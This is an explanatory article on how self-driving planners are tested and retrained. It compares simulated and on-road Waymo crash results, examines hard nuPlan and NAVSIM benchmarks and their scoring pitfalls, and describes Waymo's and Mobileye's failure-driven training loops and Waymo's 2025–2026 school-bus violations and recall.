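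Comparing Waymo's software with the original drivers favors the software, since some of those drivers were drunk and others may have been distracted. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022) therefore adds a tougher comparison, with a model of a sober driver who is always watching the hazard. In the 16 responder cases where the software had to brake or steer urgently, it prevented 12 crashes and the model driver prevented 10. It also reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for the model driver.

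A difference of two crashes is small. The model driver also began each emergency at the speed and position that Waymo's software had chosen, so the comparison covers only the reaction, not the driving before it. That earlier driving mattered in the 2021 study, where the software avoided 32 responder crashes, 20 of them without an urgent manoeuvre.

### What the simulations foretold

Waymo has since published crash data for 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas, up to June 2026. Other researchers can download the data, which come from reports that US regulators require. Waymo calculates that, on surface streets, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

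The table shows these results beside the 2021 simulations. The simulated figures cover both initiators and responders, and the road figures cover crashes with any injury, regardless of fault.

| Type of crash | Simulated fatal crashes avoided | Injury crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's injury crashes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At an intersection | 53 of 57 | 404 | 15 | −96% |
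| With a pedestrian | 16 of 16 | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 4 of 4 | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Single vehicle | 6 of 6 | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Front-to-rear | 2 of 5 | 169 | 88 | −48% |

The simulations predicted the pattern well. Crashes that a driver can prevent by obeying the rules and paying attention have nearly disappeared. Front-to-rear crashes, the one type that the software often failed to avoid in simulation, now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. The published totals don't show how often the Waymo vehicle was the one in front. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, which reproduces a report to the US road safety regulator, describes a case in which it was. In June 2026 a fast-moving SUV ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries.

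The simulation and road results agree less closely than they may appear to in the table. Five simulated front-to-rear crashes are too few to predict a 48% reduction, or even to distinguish a likely reduction of 30% from one of 70%. The simulations used fatal crashes from one city and Waymo's software from early 2021, while the road data cover mostly lesser injuries, several cities and many later software versions. It is a coincidence that 82% is both the share of responder crashes avoided in simulation and the reduction in injury crashes on the road.

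The simulations also could not have produced a crash rate, even with more reconstructed crashes, because replaying human crashes measures only how many of them a self-driving vehicle would fail to prevent. Its crash rate also includes new crashes that people would not have had. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that other drivers might misread a self-driving vehicle's intentions or behave differently around it. The low total in the road data suggests that new kinds of injury crash have been uncommon so far.

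Self-driving cars have made new kinds of mistakes. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reports that the recall followed several incidents in which Waymo's vehicles drove past ramp closures into construction sites. A test set of fatal human crashes from Chandler would not have tested for this mistake. Such mistakes may be missing from injury statistics until somebody is hurt, so a low crash rate does not show that they are rare.

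Mileage is still a problem for estimating deaths. Waymo's 271.3 million miles are almost the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but Waymo considers them too few for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes in the areas where it drives. It still cites the 2021 simulations as evidence of how its vehicles could prevent deaths. So few deaths are expected over this distance that a single one makes a large difference, and deciding whether to count it can be difficult. According to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026), a man in Dallas died in August 2026 after a car hit him and he then struck a Waymo vehicle in the opposite lane. Counting one such death would raise the distance needed to match the national benchmark from 275 million miles to 435 million, even if no driver in the Waymo vehicle's position could have prevented it.

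## What hard test sets show and what they hide

Developers build a hard test set by choosing scenes for their difficulty instead of sampling from the natural distribution. They may pick recordings that an existing planner handled badly, search the logs for unusual events, or add hazards to ordinary scenes. SafeShift's held-back fifth of scenes is one such set for predictors. Several widely used hard sets for planners come from nuPlan, and researchers usually report results on them alongside results on Val14, an ordinary nuPlan test.

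Val14 has 1,118 scenes of 14 types, such as starting a left turn or waiting for a pedestrian. The planner drives in simulation and gets a score from 0 to 100 for each scene. Causing a collision or leaving the road reduces the score to zero. Otherwise, the score is mainly a weighted average of measures of progress, comfort, speed-limit compliance and safe time to collision. In the non-reactive version, the surrounding traffic replays its recorded movements. In the reactive version, other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a simple rule for staying in lane at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead.

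The average score over all scenes, like an average displacement error, can hide complete failures. *Mosaic* (2026), a paper on combining planners, reports a reactive score of 92.2 for PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner that won the nuPlan challenge. That average includes 35 scenes with a score of zero. PDM-Closed averaged about 95 in the other 1,083 scenes, so fixing all 35 failures would add only 3 points. If a planner fixed them but lost 3 points for comfort or progress in every other scene, its average would be no better.

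An average score also hides a missing skill when the scenes rarely require it. PDM-Closed scores 92 on nuPlan even though it cannot change lanes. It follows the centre line of its lane, simulates 15 candidate paths that combine five speeds with three sideways positions within a metre of the line, and picks the best using a formula modelled on nuPlan's score.

### Adding hazards to recorded scenes

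The interPlan benchmark tests for such missing skills. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, made its 80 scenes by altering nuPlan recordings, with ten scenes for each of eight situations:

- **Obstacles.** The team added construction cones, crashed cars, parked vehicles that the planner can edge past, and parked vehicles that it can pass only by using the oncoming lane.
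- **Jaywalkers.** Pedestrians step out at places such as bus stops. The approach of the ego vehicle triggers them, so it always has a chance to react.
- **Forced lane changes.** A new destination requires the planner to change lanes, in light, medium or heavy traffic. Some of the other drivers brake as soon as the ego vehicle enters their lane, and others only once it is fully in.

Hallgarten and colleagues also changed the scoring so that a planner that gets stuck behind an obstacle scores zero and completed lane changes count towards the average. They dropped the penalty for driving against the traffic in the overtaking and crash scenes, where using the oncoming lane is correct. All the learned planners had been trained only on unaltered nuPlan scenes.

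The table shows some of the results. IDM+MOBIL adds a rule for safe lane changes to IDM. DTPP and GameFormer are learned planners. In the hybrid, the language model Llama-7B chooses a behaviour, such as merging left or waiting, and PDM-Closed plans the path.

| | IDM+MOBIL | PDM-Closed | DTPP | GameFormer | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Val14 (ordinary) | 75 | 92 | 73 | 75 | – |
| interPlan, all scenes | 31 | 42 | 25 | 11 | 53 |
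| Construction zone | 21 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 27 |
| Crash site | 0 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 20 |
| Jaywalker | 66 | 48 | 44 | 48 | 48 |
| Edging past a parked vehicle | 0 | 74 | 10 | 0 | 93 |
| Overtaking a parked vehicle | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Lane change, light traffic | 71 | 62 | 40 | 0 | 81 |
| Lane change, medium traffic | 21 | 62 | 36 | 20 | 48 |
| Lane change, heavy traffic | 70 | 62 | 34 | 21 | 80 |
| Lane-change scenes that reached the goal lane | 52% | 0% | 33% | 30% | 43% |
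| Lane-change scenes without a collision | 80% | 100% | 93% | 87% | 87% |

Every planner with a Val14 score did far worse on interPlan, and the ranking changed. GameFormer matched IDM+MOBIL on Val14's ordinary driving but scored only about a third as high as IDM+MOBIL on interPlan's altered scenes. The rule-based planners beat all the purely learned ones there, although learning is supposed to help planners handle situations that nobody wrote a rule for.

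The interPlan score can also hide a planner's failure to complete its task. PDM-Closed scored 62 in the lane-change scenes without ever reaching the goal lane, because it drove safely and smoothly in the wrong one. IDM+MOBIL reached the goal lane about half the time but averaged only 54, since it sometimes collided or left the road. More than half of PDM-Closed's total came from scenes in which it never completed the task. Scoring a missed turn above a crash is reasonable, but a reader who sees only PDM-Closed's overall score of 42 may conclude that it changes lanes better than its rivals.

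A planner can also pass a hard scene by accident. PDM-Open, a learned planner that ignores other vehicles, got past a parked car because it failed to follow a bend.

*Mosaic* reports a higher interPlan score of 54.1 for a planner that chooses at each moment between paths from PDM-Closed and from FlowDrive*, a mostly learned planner that scored 44.1 alone. In the crash-site scenes, each planner scored zero individually and the combination scored 29.8, so combining them added a new ability. But over half of the combination's 10-point advantage over FlowDrive* came from lane changes in medium and heavy traffic, where it scored 62 and 63, compared with about 40 for FlowDrive*. PDM-Closed gets almost exactly the same scores there by staying in its lane.

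### Choosing scenes that one planner failed

Two smaller nuPlan sets allow a more direct comparison between ordinary and hard recordings. Test14-random contains 261 randomly chosen scenes, and Test14-hard contains 272. According to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), the hard set consists of the 20 scenes of each type on which the planner PDM-Closed performed worst. The paper criticises this method because it builds one planner's weaknesses into the test.

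The table compares six planners and a replay of the original human drive. The Test14 scores come from *DriveZero* (2026), a report by the carmaker Xiaomi EV, whose own planner is DriveRL. The interPlan scores come from *Mosaic* and from Sun and colleagues.

| Planner | Random, non-reactive | Hard, non-reactive | Random, reactive | Hard, reactive | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drive, replayed | 94.0 | 86.0 | 75.9 | 68.8 | 14.8 |
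| IDM | 70.4 | 56.2 | 74.4 | 62.3 | 31.2 |
| PDM-Closed | 90.1 | 65.1 | 91.6 | 75.2 | 41.2 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 85.6 | 69.7 | 79.6 | 61.6 | 30.5 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 89.2 | 76.0 | 82.9 | 69.2 | 24.7 |
| Plan-R1 (learned) | 91.2 | 77.5 | 90.0 | 77.2 | – |
| DriveRL (learned) | 94.5 | 90.0 | 95.0 | 89.2 | – |

In non-reactive traffic, PDM-Closed drops from third of the six planners on the random set to fifth on the hard set, losing 25 points while the others lose between 5 and 16. The same effect makes a new predictor look good on an older one's failures. In reactive traffic, PDM-Closed loses 16 points but drops only from second to third, while PlanTF falls behind IDM. On interPlan, even plain IDM beats Diffusion Planner, which beat it in all four Test14 columns. "Hard" therefore does not refer to a single property that some planners handle better than others.

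The human scores are not an upper limit, because they come from replaying recorded drives. A replayed car cannot respond when reactive traffic departs from the recording, or avoid an obstacle that interPlan added later. Even in the original traffic, the replay scores 8 points lower on the hard set than on the random one. Some scenes in the hard set may contain driving that the score penalises, or recording errors.

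Scenes with low scores often turn out to be faulty. Hallgarten and colleagues examined the 51 Val14 scenes in which PDM-Closed scored below 60:

| What went wrong | Scenes |
|---|---|
| The ego vehicle started off the road or too close to an obstacle | 13 |
| An object suddenly appeared in front of it | 7 |
| The simulated traffic drove dangerously, for example through a red light | 8 |
| PDM-Closed failed at basic driving, such as getting stuck at a stop line | 13 |
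| It hit a pedestrian who was only replaying a recording | 6 |
| It collided with merging traffic that did not react | 4 |

At least 28 of the 51 scenes reflect problems with the simulation, and none contains an interactive lane change. Among the scenes that better planners still fail, an even higher proportion are faulty. Of the 16 collisions that *Mosaic*'s planner still had on Val14, ten were unavoidable for any planner because the scene began just before a crash or contained objects that did not exist, and two more were the other vehicle's fault.

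### What made the scenes hard

Adding the missing skills to PDM-Closed is one way to find out how much of the difficulty comes from lacking them. *RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a rule-based planner called RAD. PDM-Closed fixes its possible routes at the start of a scene, while RAD searches for routes again at every step, considers neighbouring lanes and can briefly relax traffic rules when something blocks the way. RAD also adds typical human paths to its candidates.

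RAD's score rose from 92.1 to 92.3 on Val14, from 75.2 to 80.5 on Test14-hard in reactive traffic, and from 42 to 72 on interPlan. Adding a learned planner that reasons in words raised the interPlan score to 74. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that many scenes count as hard because PDM-Closed lacked simple abilities such as changing lanes, not because they demand a subtle understanding of traffic.

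The interPlan result supports that conclusion well, although Ghosh and colleagues checked RAD's components on other interPlan scenes, so its designers were familiar with the kinds of obstacle. Their claim that RAD closes most of the gap to human driving on Test14-hard is weaker, because they compare the planners' scores in reactive traffic with the human score of 86.0 in non-reactive traffic. In reactive traffic, the replayed human drive scores 68.8, which is lower than either planner's score.

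### Hard tests for planners that use cameras

A planner that drives from camera images is harder to test, because a recording shows only the view from the path that the human driver took. Early tests therefore relied on displacement error. *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), from KE:SAI, a research organisation that works on AI for driving, points out that driving at a different speed in the same lane can score worse on this measure than swerving off the road.

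To deal with this, Xu and colleagues asked people to rate several possible paths in Waymo's dataset of rare events, which the team drew from 0.03% of the company's logged miles. A planner's score depends on how closely its path matches the ones the raters preferred. Waymo's *End-to-End Driving* reports about 4,000 segments, with examples such as a flock of birds, a deer at night, a fallen scooter and a car driving against traffic at 70 miles per hour. The ratings allow more than one good answer, but the test is still open-loop.

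NAVSIM, a benchmark built on nuPlan recordings, goes part of the way towards closed-loop testing. It simulates the planner's path for a few seconds without letting the planner revise it, then scores safety, comfort and progress. Its ordinary test is navtest. The hard one, navhard, has a second stage that reconstructs what the cameras would have seen from a different position and starts the planner there, to test whether it can recover after leaving the recorded path. The scores below come from *DriveZero*.

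| Planner | Input | navtest | navhard |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Exact positions | 89.1 | 56.6 |
| DriveRL | Exact positions | 95.8 | 55.6 |
| DrivoR-Scale | Cameras | 94.6 | 54.6 |
| DriveZero | Cameras | 94.8 | 51.5 |
| DriveZero-Scale | Cameras | 95.3 | 57.1 |

PDM-Closed ranks last of these five on navtest but second on navhard, so it rises on this hard set after falling on Test14-hard. Both PDM-Closed and DriveRL have the advantage of exact positions, yet DriveRL drops from first to third. Navtest and navhard also use different scoring formulas, and navhard's includes extra measures such as lane keeping, so part of the change in ranking may come from the scoring rather than the scenes.

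DriveZero-Scale is DriveZero trained with an additional 237,000 simulated scenes unlike those in the logs. The added scenes raised its score by only half a point on navtest, the ordinary test, but by 5.6 points on navhard. All of the navhard gain came from the displaced starting positions, where the score rose by 8.3 points. The score fell by 1.8 points in navhard's first stage, which uses the recorded positions.

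*DriveZero* also reports that its planner scored higher than the human driver on navtest, 95.3 to 94.8. The human had perfect scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and lost points almost entirely for progress (87.5, compared with 92.5 for DriveZero-Scale). The planner therefore scored higher overall by getting further along the route, although it did slightly worse on safety.

Newer tests let the planner drive through reconstructed scenes, where its actions affect what happens next. DriveZero-Scale scored 46.6 out of 100 on one of these, HUGSIM, without training on the benchmark. In September 2026, KE:SAI, NVIDIA and OpenDriveLab, a group at the University of Hong Kong, announced a challenge based on a similar simulator called AlpaSim, with test scenes that participants have not seen. Fail2Drive, described in KE:SAI's *Talks*, instead uses 100 paired routes in the CARLA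 simulator, with 30 objects and 70 scenarios that are new to the planners. Leading planners showed a large drop in performance in this test.

### One open model on six benchmarks

Researchers often tune a planner separately for each benchmark, which makes it hard to tell whether a good score on a hard set comes from better driving or better tuning. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (November 2026) avoids this problem by testing one set of weights on six benchmarks. The model has 68 million parameters, uses a front camera, and trained for less than a day on eight graphics processors with about 1,800 hours of public driving data.

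KE:SAI reports that, on each benchmark, its planner performs about as well as the best published planner that only imitates human driving and has no benchmark-specific tuning. That comparison excludes many of the highest scores above, which come from planners that use rules or reinforcement learning. In AlpaSim, KE:SAI's planner also beat NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1, which was trained on 80,000 hours of selected driving.

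The training recipe tackles a problem that uneventful data causes. In ordinary driving, a vehicle's current speed is usually a good guide to its speed a few seconds later, so a planner can do well in training by simply keeping its speed. It then brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. KE:SAI's remedy is to withhold information instead of upsampling hard scenes:

1. The network first learns to interpret images, without knowing its own speed or route.
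2. It then learns to drive with its speed as an input, but still without points to follow along the route.
3. Finally, it receives up to three route points. Training leaves each one out 91% of the time, so about three-quarters of the examples contain none (0.91³ ≈ 0.75).

The release includes a public log of more than 50 experiments, some of which failed. KE:SAI calls four elements central to the recipe: the training stages, the omission of route points, a planning method that can represent several possible paths, and a second camera image from one second earlier. Rebalancing the data is not one of the four.

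### How much a difference in scores means

Hard test sets are small, so their average scores are imprecise. Suppose a planner scores 0 in half of interPlan's 80 scenes and 85 in the rest, for an average of 42.5. If the scenes were a random sample of similar situations, the standard error of that average would be about 4.8 points. For a single situation with ten scenes, it would be about 13. Each scene contributes up to 1.25 points to the average. Hallgarten and colleagues' hybrid scored 53 with Llama-7B and 48 with the larger Llama-13B, a difference equal to the full score on four scenes. Comparing planners on the same scenes removes some of this uncertainty, but not enough to settle a difference of a few points.

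Ordinary test sets can also have too few scenes of a particular kind. *Sequence of Expert* (2025) shows that Val14 has only 14 scenes in which the car is behind a long vehicle. Sun and colleagues found that PlanTF's score in reactive traffic fell from 76.3 on Val14 to 70.8 on a larger set of 4,790 scenes. Papers also disagree on the size of interPlan, which *G2DP* (2026) describes as having 335 scenes, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

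The behaviour of other traffic can affect a ranking as much as the choice of scenes. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced the rule-driven vehicles with learned ones that react more like people. This changed the order of the planners, and changed it more on Test14-hard when the measure required good performance in every respect. DriveRL may lead partly because it trained among the same two kinds of traffic that the standard test uses, recorded vehicles and an approximation of IDM.

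These scores don't account for how often each situation occurs, so they can't be used as crash rates. In interPlan, crash sites count as much as lane changes in light traffic. Val14 isn't a natural sample of driving either, since it has 100 scenes of starting a left turn but only 15 of following another vehicle in lane.

### Critical scenarios in approval tests

Regulators must also choose which scenes to test when they decide whether a vehicle may go on sale. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles, which take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict test methods and pass marks, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website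 that tracks vehicle regulations.

A manufacturer has to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads to support its safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* describes draft guidance that covers ordinary, critical and failure situations, and how to show that a simulation is credible. Manufacturers therefore choose many of the test scenarios themselves, and they know the scenarios behind their own safety case in advance.

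The European Union has its own regulation, 2022/1426, which the European Commission amended in 2026, partly to align it with the UN framework. The 2022 version has a public annex that lists a minimum set of traffic scenarios, including lane changes and turns across traffic. Developers can therefore prepare for these kinds of scenes, although the exact speeds and distances also matter, as they did in the scripted braking tests. To test whether a vehicle can handle scenes its maker did not prepare for, an authority would need scenes the maker has not seen, like those withheld in the AlpaSim challenge.

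## How companies turn road failures into training data

Self-driving companies also get scenes that nobody chose in advance, from the mistakes their own vehicles make on the road. Each mistake may point to a kind of scene that earlier training and tests did not cover well enough. Companies that run or supply fleets describe a loop with roughly six steps:

1. Detect a failure in the driving logs, or hear about it from passengers or the public.
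2. Search existing recordings for similar scenes.
3. Create variants of those scenes in simulation.
4. Retrain the models on the recordings and variants.
5. Retest the new version in simulation.
6. Release it to the fleet and watch for the failure to return.

Like loss-driven sampling, the loop uses the current model's failures to choose what it trains on next, but it also adds new scenes instead of only repeating old ones. Zheng and colleagues at Li Auto showed that training on new recordings of situations a model handles poorly can greatly reduce its open-loop error in those situations. Waymo and the driving-technology company Mobileye have described their loops, but neither description includes comparable measurements.

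### Waymo's critic

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three systems: a Driver, a Simulator and a Critic that grades driving. When the Critic finds poor driving in the fleet's logs, Waymo generates a better response to the same situation and trains the Driver on it. The new version then drives in the Simulator, where the Critic checks that the problem is fixed. Before releasing any software update that affects safety, Waymo applies the twelve acceptance criteria in *Safe to Deploy* (2025).

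The better response is necessary because a planner that imitated the log would learn to repeat the mistake. This matters more now that Waymo has far more mileage from its driverless cars than from human drivers. The post doesn't explain how the company generates the better responses or checks that they are right.

Waymo also trains the Driver by reinforcement learning in a second, inner loop that runs entirely in simulation. It has a generative model that can create variants of real events (Waymo, 2026). The model can start from a recording, such as an encounter with a vehicle going the wrong way, and continue it with artificial camera and lidar images. Developers can also change the weather or the time of day with text prompts.

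In its August 2026 post, Waymo explains that without a discerning critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". But the Driver, Simulator and Critic all derive from the same underlying model. If that model misreads a certain signal, the Driver may respond wrongly and the Critic may fail to flag the error. Waymo has some protection against this because passengers and local communities report problems, engineers examine the most complex cases, and a separate system in the car checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws.

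### Mobileye's search for repeatable failures

Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (May 2026) introduces two tools. Meteor looks for kinds of scene that a model repeatedly gets wrong, and Genario generates more examples of them. Mobileye does not try to train on "black swans", which it defines as combinations of rare conditions that will essentially never recur.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, explain how Meteor decides whether a failure is repeatable. An AI model that handles both images and text first describes every clip in a collection of millions of hours of driving. It writes about 120 words on each and scores it for visibility, rarity and complexity. Meteor then works through these steps:

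1. Take a scene that the current driving model gets wrong and propose a cause in words.
2. Turn the proposed cause into several searches of the collection.
3. Rank the results and choose the most informative scenes.
4. Run the current model on them. If its loss is significantly higher than average, accept the explanation.
5. Send these scenes to training, with generated ones added if there are too few recordings.

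In the published example, Meteor starts from the hypothesis that a model fails to detect pedestrians unless their head, torso and legs are all visible. It searches for phrases such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood". This is a perception failure, and Mobileye gives no equally detailed example of a prediction or planning failure.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call the underlying objective "scenario boosting":

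minimise over θ: the maximum over s of [the average of ℓ(θ, x) over examples x drawn from G(s)]

As before, θ denotes the model's parameters and ℓ its loss. A scenario s is a description such as "motorcycle rider head-on to traffic", and G(s) supplies recorded or generated examples of it. Like the robust optimisation of Sagawa and colleagues, Meteor concentrates on the group with the highest average loss, but it proposes new groups during training instead of using a set fixed from the start.

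Averaging within each scenario protects training from isolated errors in the data. Suppose the model's usual loss is 1, and one mislabelled clip has a loss of 50. If Meteor finds 199 similar clips with a loss of 1, the average is about 1.2, so it rejects the explanation. It would accept an explanation supported by 200 clips of fallen motorcyclists with an average loss of 5. A method that upsampled the single worst clip would choose the mislabelled one.

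This protection fails when the same error affects a whole category. If automatic labelling puts every fallen rider in the wrong place, the average loss stays high and Meteor sends all of those incorrect labels to training. Meteor can also search only for failures that can be named, and some may have no convenient name because they depend on exact speeds and distances.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue against simply collecting more data because loss falls slowly as data grow. If loss is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.1, an exponent they take from language models, cutting it from one in a hundred to one in a million takes 10⁴⁰ times as much data. Zheng and colleagues measured an exponent of −0.188 for displacement error in driving, which would lower the figure to about 10²¹, still an impossible amount. Both figures extrapolate far beyond any experiment, and neither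 training loss nor displacement error measures crash rate. *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026), also by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, adds a theoretical model in which a case ten times rarer takes a hundred times as many training steps to learn.

Targeted training may well be cheaper than collecting everything, but Mobileye has not published failure rates from before and after Meteor's retraining.

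### How Waymo's cars began to pass school buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, and wait until it stops signaling. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove on too early. These failures and the company's attempts to correct them are unusually well documented because two federal agencies and a school district investigated.

In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, Waymo traces the problem to a software release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that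 a Waymo car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on.

The failure therefore arose from the interaction between prediction and planning. A test of the predictor alone could easily have missed it, since a small change in a forecast can alter a planner's decision. The release may have improved predictions on average while making the car's behaviour worse in one rare situation.

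The situation was also too rare to show up in fleet-wide averages. In October 2025, when Austin's school district was recording about 1.5 violations a week, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. Koopman, an engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety, argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if the failures were new, a good record over many earlier miles was weak evidence about them, because different software had driven those miles.

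On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring detected a car that slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then continued. The company's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. The regulator opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report about an incident in Atlanta, also on 22 September. A Waymo car there had stopped for a bus and then driven around it, close to children who were getting off.

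### The first fix

On 30 October Waymo decided to correct the software without waiting for its next regular release, and it installed the update across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. According to NHTSA's recall report, the new software no longer prioritised getting out of another vehicle's way over waiting for a school bus. The update also included unspecified improvements to behaviour around school buses. As described, the main correction changed the planner's priorities, and nothing in the report indicates that Waymo retrained a model on school-bus scenes.

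Austin's school district, Austin ISD, could count violations because all 519 of its buses had cameras. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the first 19 to between 19 August and 14 November. In a letter of 20 November, Austin ISD (2025) complained that five of them had happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the roads while children travel to and from school.

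Waymo refused, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the company considered its updated cars better than human drivers in these situations. The five violations are weak evidence against the fix, because all happened before 17 November and may have involved cars that did not yet have it.

However, the fix appears to have addressed only part of the problem. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations, all between 25 September and 14 November, to the fault it had found, so at least seven of Austin's 19 violations had no such link. Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, quotes the district's head of transportation, Kris Hafezizadeh, as saying some cars had not stopped at all. The fault in the recall report affected cars that were stopping or had already stopped, so it would not explain those cases.

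On 10 December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. All of them already had the update, so the recall did not change the software further.

### Violations after the fix

In December, Waymo also collected data with help from the Austin school district, which provided a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour session. The data covered "various light patterns and conditions", according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). This was a direct way to get more examples of a rare scene, although a parking lot lacks the moving traffic and boarding children of a real stop.

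Hafezizadeh told Ekbatani that another two or three violations followed the session. By mid-January the district's total had reached 24. The fix did not end the violations, though it may have reduced them. Five violations in nearly nine weeks is a lower rate than 19 in about twelve and a half, but the numbers are small and the later period included school holidays. If schools were closed for three of those weeks, about nine violations would be expected at the earlier rate, and the chance of seeing five or fewer would still be more than one in ten.

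One of the later violations involved a human mistake. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs it from video. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on a five-lane road in Austin. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", although the bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, and the car drove on. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

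The question suggests that the software could not reliably interpret the signals, which is a different problem from the one Waymo had described in its recall. Training on more light patterns might reduce how often the software asks such questions, but it would not protect the car from a wrong answer. That would require better procedures for the assistants or a planner that keeps waiting when sensor data contradicts their answer.

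Another violation followed on 14 January. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports one more on 25 March, while children were boarding.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA will examine whether the software fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query could lead NHTSA to demand another recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) emphasises.

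The fix could have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them happened after it. The August release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete, while the period since then could be as long as 50 weeks. If incidents had fallen by 80%, from ten a week to two, there would have been 90 in the first nine weeks and 100 in the next 50. NHTSA has kept the total confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the actual rates.

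Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) also reports this statement. Every Austin bus has cameras, so several months without a citation there would be a good sign, even allowing for the summer holidays. A lack of citations means less in places like Atlanta, where Koopman notes that detection depends on a bystander seeing the car. None of the school-bus incidents had resulted in a collision when the NTSB began its investigation in January 2026.

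It is also unclear whether Waymo's cars break school-bus rules more often than human drivers do. Koopman roughly estimates that they did so perhaps ten times as often, while Waymo maintains that its cars do better than people. Neither has published the calculation. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, but a fair comparison would also require knowing how often Waymo's cars and human drivers encounter a stopped bus.

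### Why the case is not a clean test of retraining

Waymo has not disclosed whether it trained any model on the data from the December session, and it may have used the data only for testing, so the later violations do not show that training on a rare scene failed. The August release took about four weeks to reach most of the fleet, so even if Waymo retrained its software immediately after the session, some cars might not have had the new version by mid-January.

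If the cars have improved since March, the cause is equally uncertain. Retraining could be responsible, but so could a new rule in the planner, better instructions for remote assistants or routes that avoid school buses. Neither Waymo nor either agency has publicly explained whether the violations after the fix came mainly from perception, prediction, planning or remote assistance. Only one of those violations has a detailed public account, and in that case the car had correctly stopped before a person gave it the wrong answer.

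The NTSB is still investigating the probable cause of the Austin incidents and intends to issue safety recommendations. When the investigation began, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it in 2027 or early 2028.

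## When a model fits only the extremes it was given

As the school-bus case shows, researchers can seldom tell from driving records whether a planner has learned to handle a danger in general or only the examples its developers chose. They can test this better in simulation, where they can change one detail of a scene and keep the rest the same.

### Four failures that share a name

Engineers use the word "overfitting" for at least four failures, which have different causes and remedies.

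A model may memorise particular scenes if training repeats a few recordings very often. *FlowDrive* (2025), a paper on a planner for nuPlan, estimates that a million sampled scenes might include 350,000 with the vehicle stationary but only one lane change with a vehicle ahead. It therefore samples each type of scene in inverse proportion to its frequency. Applied strictly, this would show the planner that one lane change as often as all the stationary scenes combined. A model that has memorised its training scenes will perform much better on them than on new scenes of the same kind.

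A model may also learn a shortcut, responding to something the chosen scenes have in common instead of to the danger. If every recording of a school bus came from one parking lot, a planner might learn to stop for the parking lot. Held-out recordings from the same lot would not expose the problem. It shows only if the model's behaviour changes when someone changes the shared feature, or stays the same when the danger changes.

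A third possibility is that hard scenes displace the examples of ordinary driving that the model needs. The model then does better on hard tests but worse on easy ones, as happened to Waymo's planners on quiet roads. Planners that become too cautious after training on unavoidable crashes have a similar problem.

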